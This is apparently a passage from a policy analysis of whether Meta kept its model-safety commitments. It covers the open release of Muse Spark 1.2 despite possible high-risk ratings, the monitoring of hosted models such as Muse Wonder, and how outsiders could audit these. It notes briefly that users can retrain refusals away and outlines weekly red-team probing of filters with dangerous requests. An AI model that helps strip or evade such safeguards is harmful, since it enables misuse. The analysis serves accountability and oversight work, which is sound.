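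A developer that promised to keep its model under control can't excuse itself by pointing out that somebody else removed the safeguards, because it gave them the means to do so. If it promised only to install safeguards, it kept that promise by including them in the published files. Supporters of open source often hold, reasonably, that people who share a useful tool are not to blame for what others do with it, but that general view doesn't settle what a particular company promised.

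The White House commitment on weight security doesn't create this problem for Meta, because it concerns theft and "unsanctioned release", and Meta sanctions its own releases.

Meta's 2026 framework is less clear. If Meta rates a model high-risk, it promises "heightened access controls to model weights" to prevent tampering and theft. Safeguards do not lower this rating. For at least three hosted models, Meta's own tests raised the possibility of a high rating:

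- Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* assessed the first Muse Spark as likely to reach high risk in chemistry and biology before safeguards.
- Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* could not rule out high risk in the same area.
- Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) could not rule it out in either chemistry and biology or hacking, and treated the model as having reached the threshold.

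Three months after that last report, Meta published the weights of version 1.2. An upgrade to version 1.1 is unlikely to be less capable in both areas. If Meta rated version 1.2 high-risk before safeguards, it gave everyone weights that it had promised to restrict. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's plan to open version 1.2 was part of a new commitment to open source. A company that promises both to publish a model and to control access to dangerous models may be unable to keep both promises.

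Meta's strongest possible answer is that its framework requires it to put the security measures in place before it considers deployment, which includes open release. On this reading, the access controls protect the weights only until Meta makes a sound decision to publish them. Meta could add that failing to rule out a high risk is different from finding one, and that version 1.2 may have passed further tests. It may also have changed the relevant rule by October, when it referred to its framework by a new name.

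The text probably allows Meta to lift the access controls in this way. But the decision to publish then depends entirely on whether the safeguards hold without those controls. Refusal training is not enough, because users can train refusals away. The reports on hosted models cover only Meta's own services.

Meta stated that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds for release. If the model was never high-risk, that is true and there was no breach. It would also be true by Meta's own judgement if the model was high-risk but Meta decided that extra safety training had reduced the risk enough. Outsiders would then have good reason to argue that Meta had ignored its promise to consider attackers who can retrain the model. To tell which case applies, they need the model's risk rating before safeguards and the results after retraining. Until Meta publishes both, whether the release was a breach remains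 an open question.

### What Meta's hosted models change

Meta keeps some models, including Muse Wonder and Muse Spark 1.3, on its own servers. It can no longer explain a failure with these models by saying that it had no access to the copies, so its promises about what happens after release can be tested again.

Some of Meta's existing promises also become more demanding. In its framework, Meta promised to watch for malicious hacking and failed safeguards across its products. This requires almost nothing of Meta for a downloaded model, but for Muse Wonder it means Meta should notice when a customer spends a week asking for working malware, and an investigator could later ask for the logs.

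Meta's risk ratings for hosted models depend on such controls. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 because it judged that several layers of safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to "moderate or lower" in every area. If outsiders showed that the filters had been failing for a month and that Meta had done nothing, they would have evidence that Meta had broken its promise to monitor and that the rating it used to justify the release was wrong.

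A security researcher could test this directly by sending a fixed set of dangerous requests through an ordinary account, reporting the ones that succeed, and repeating the set every week to see how long Meta takes to respond. Meta's bug bounty, which rewards people for reporting flaws, covers Meta AI. But Stanford CRFM found no stated policy on whether Meta would take legal action against people who do such research in good faith. Without legal protection, a researcher might reasonably decide that the test isn't worth the risk.

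Hosting also lets Meta make precise claims about its own systems. In September 2026 it launched Muse, a personal agent that carries out tasks for its user. According to the Associated Press's *Meta Launches Personal AI Agent, Muse, Emphasizes Safety and Privacy* (2026), the agent and the user's data are kept together on a dedicated, secure virtual machine, a walled-off computer simulated in software. If somebody found one user's data on another user's machine, Meta could hardly dispute that the claim was false. Meta could not make a similar claim about a copy of Muse Glimmer run by someone else.

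Meta has already reported more promptly on its hosted model than on its open-weight one. The evaluation report for Muse Spark 1.1, the hosted model, is dated 9 July 2026, the day the model launched, but Meta released Muse Spark Open without its full report. One would expect Meta to report more promptly on the open model, since it can still withdraw the hosted model but not the open one.

Even when Meta hosts a model, outsiders can see whether a filter blocks their own requests, but not whether anyone at Meta reads the alerts about other people's requests. Meta can also change a hosted model at any time, after which nobody can repeat an earlier test. The detection rate for promises about internal monitoring might well be below the 30% in the worked example. Regulators, whistleblowers and outside auditors with access to the logs could raise that rate.

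Meta could raise it too, by publishing how many accounts it bans, how many reports of misuse it receives and how quickly it fixes confirmed failures. It has a particular reason to do so for Muse Wonder. Kitson reported that Meta gives security as one reason for keeping its most advanced technology closed. That reason depends on Meta using the control it retains, and so far Meta has asked the public to take this largely on trust.
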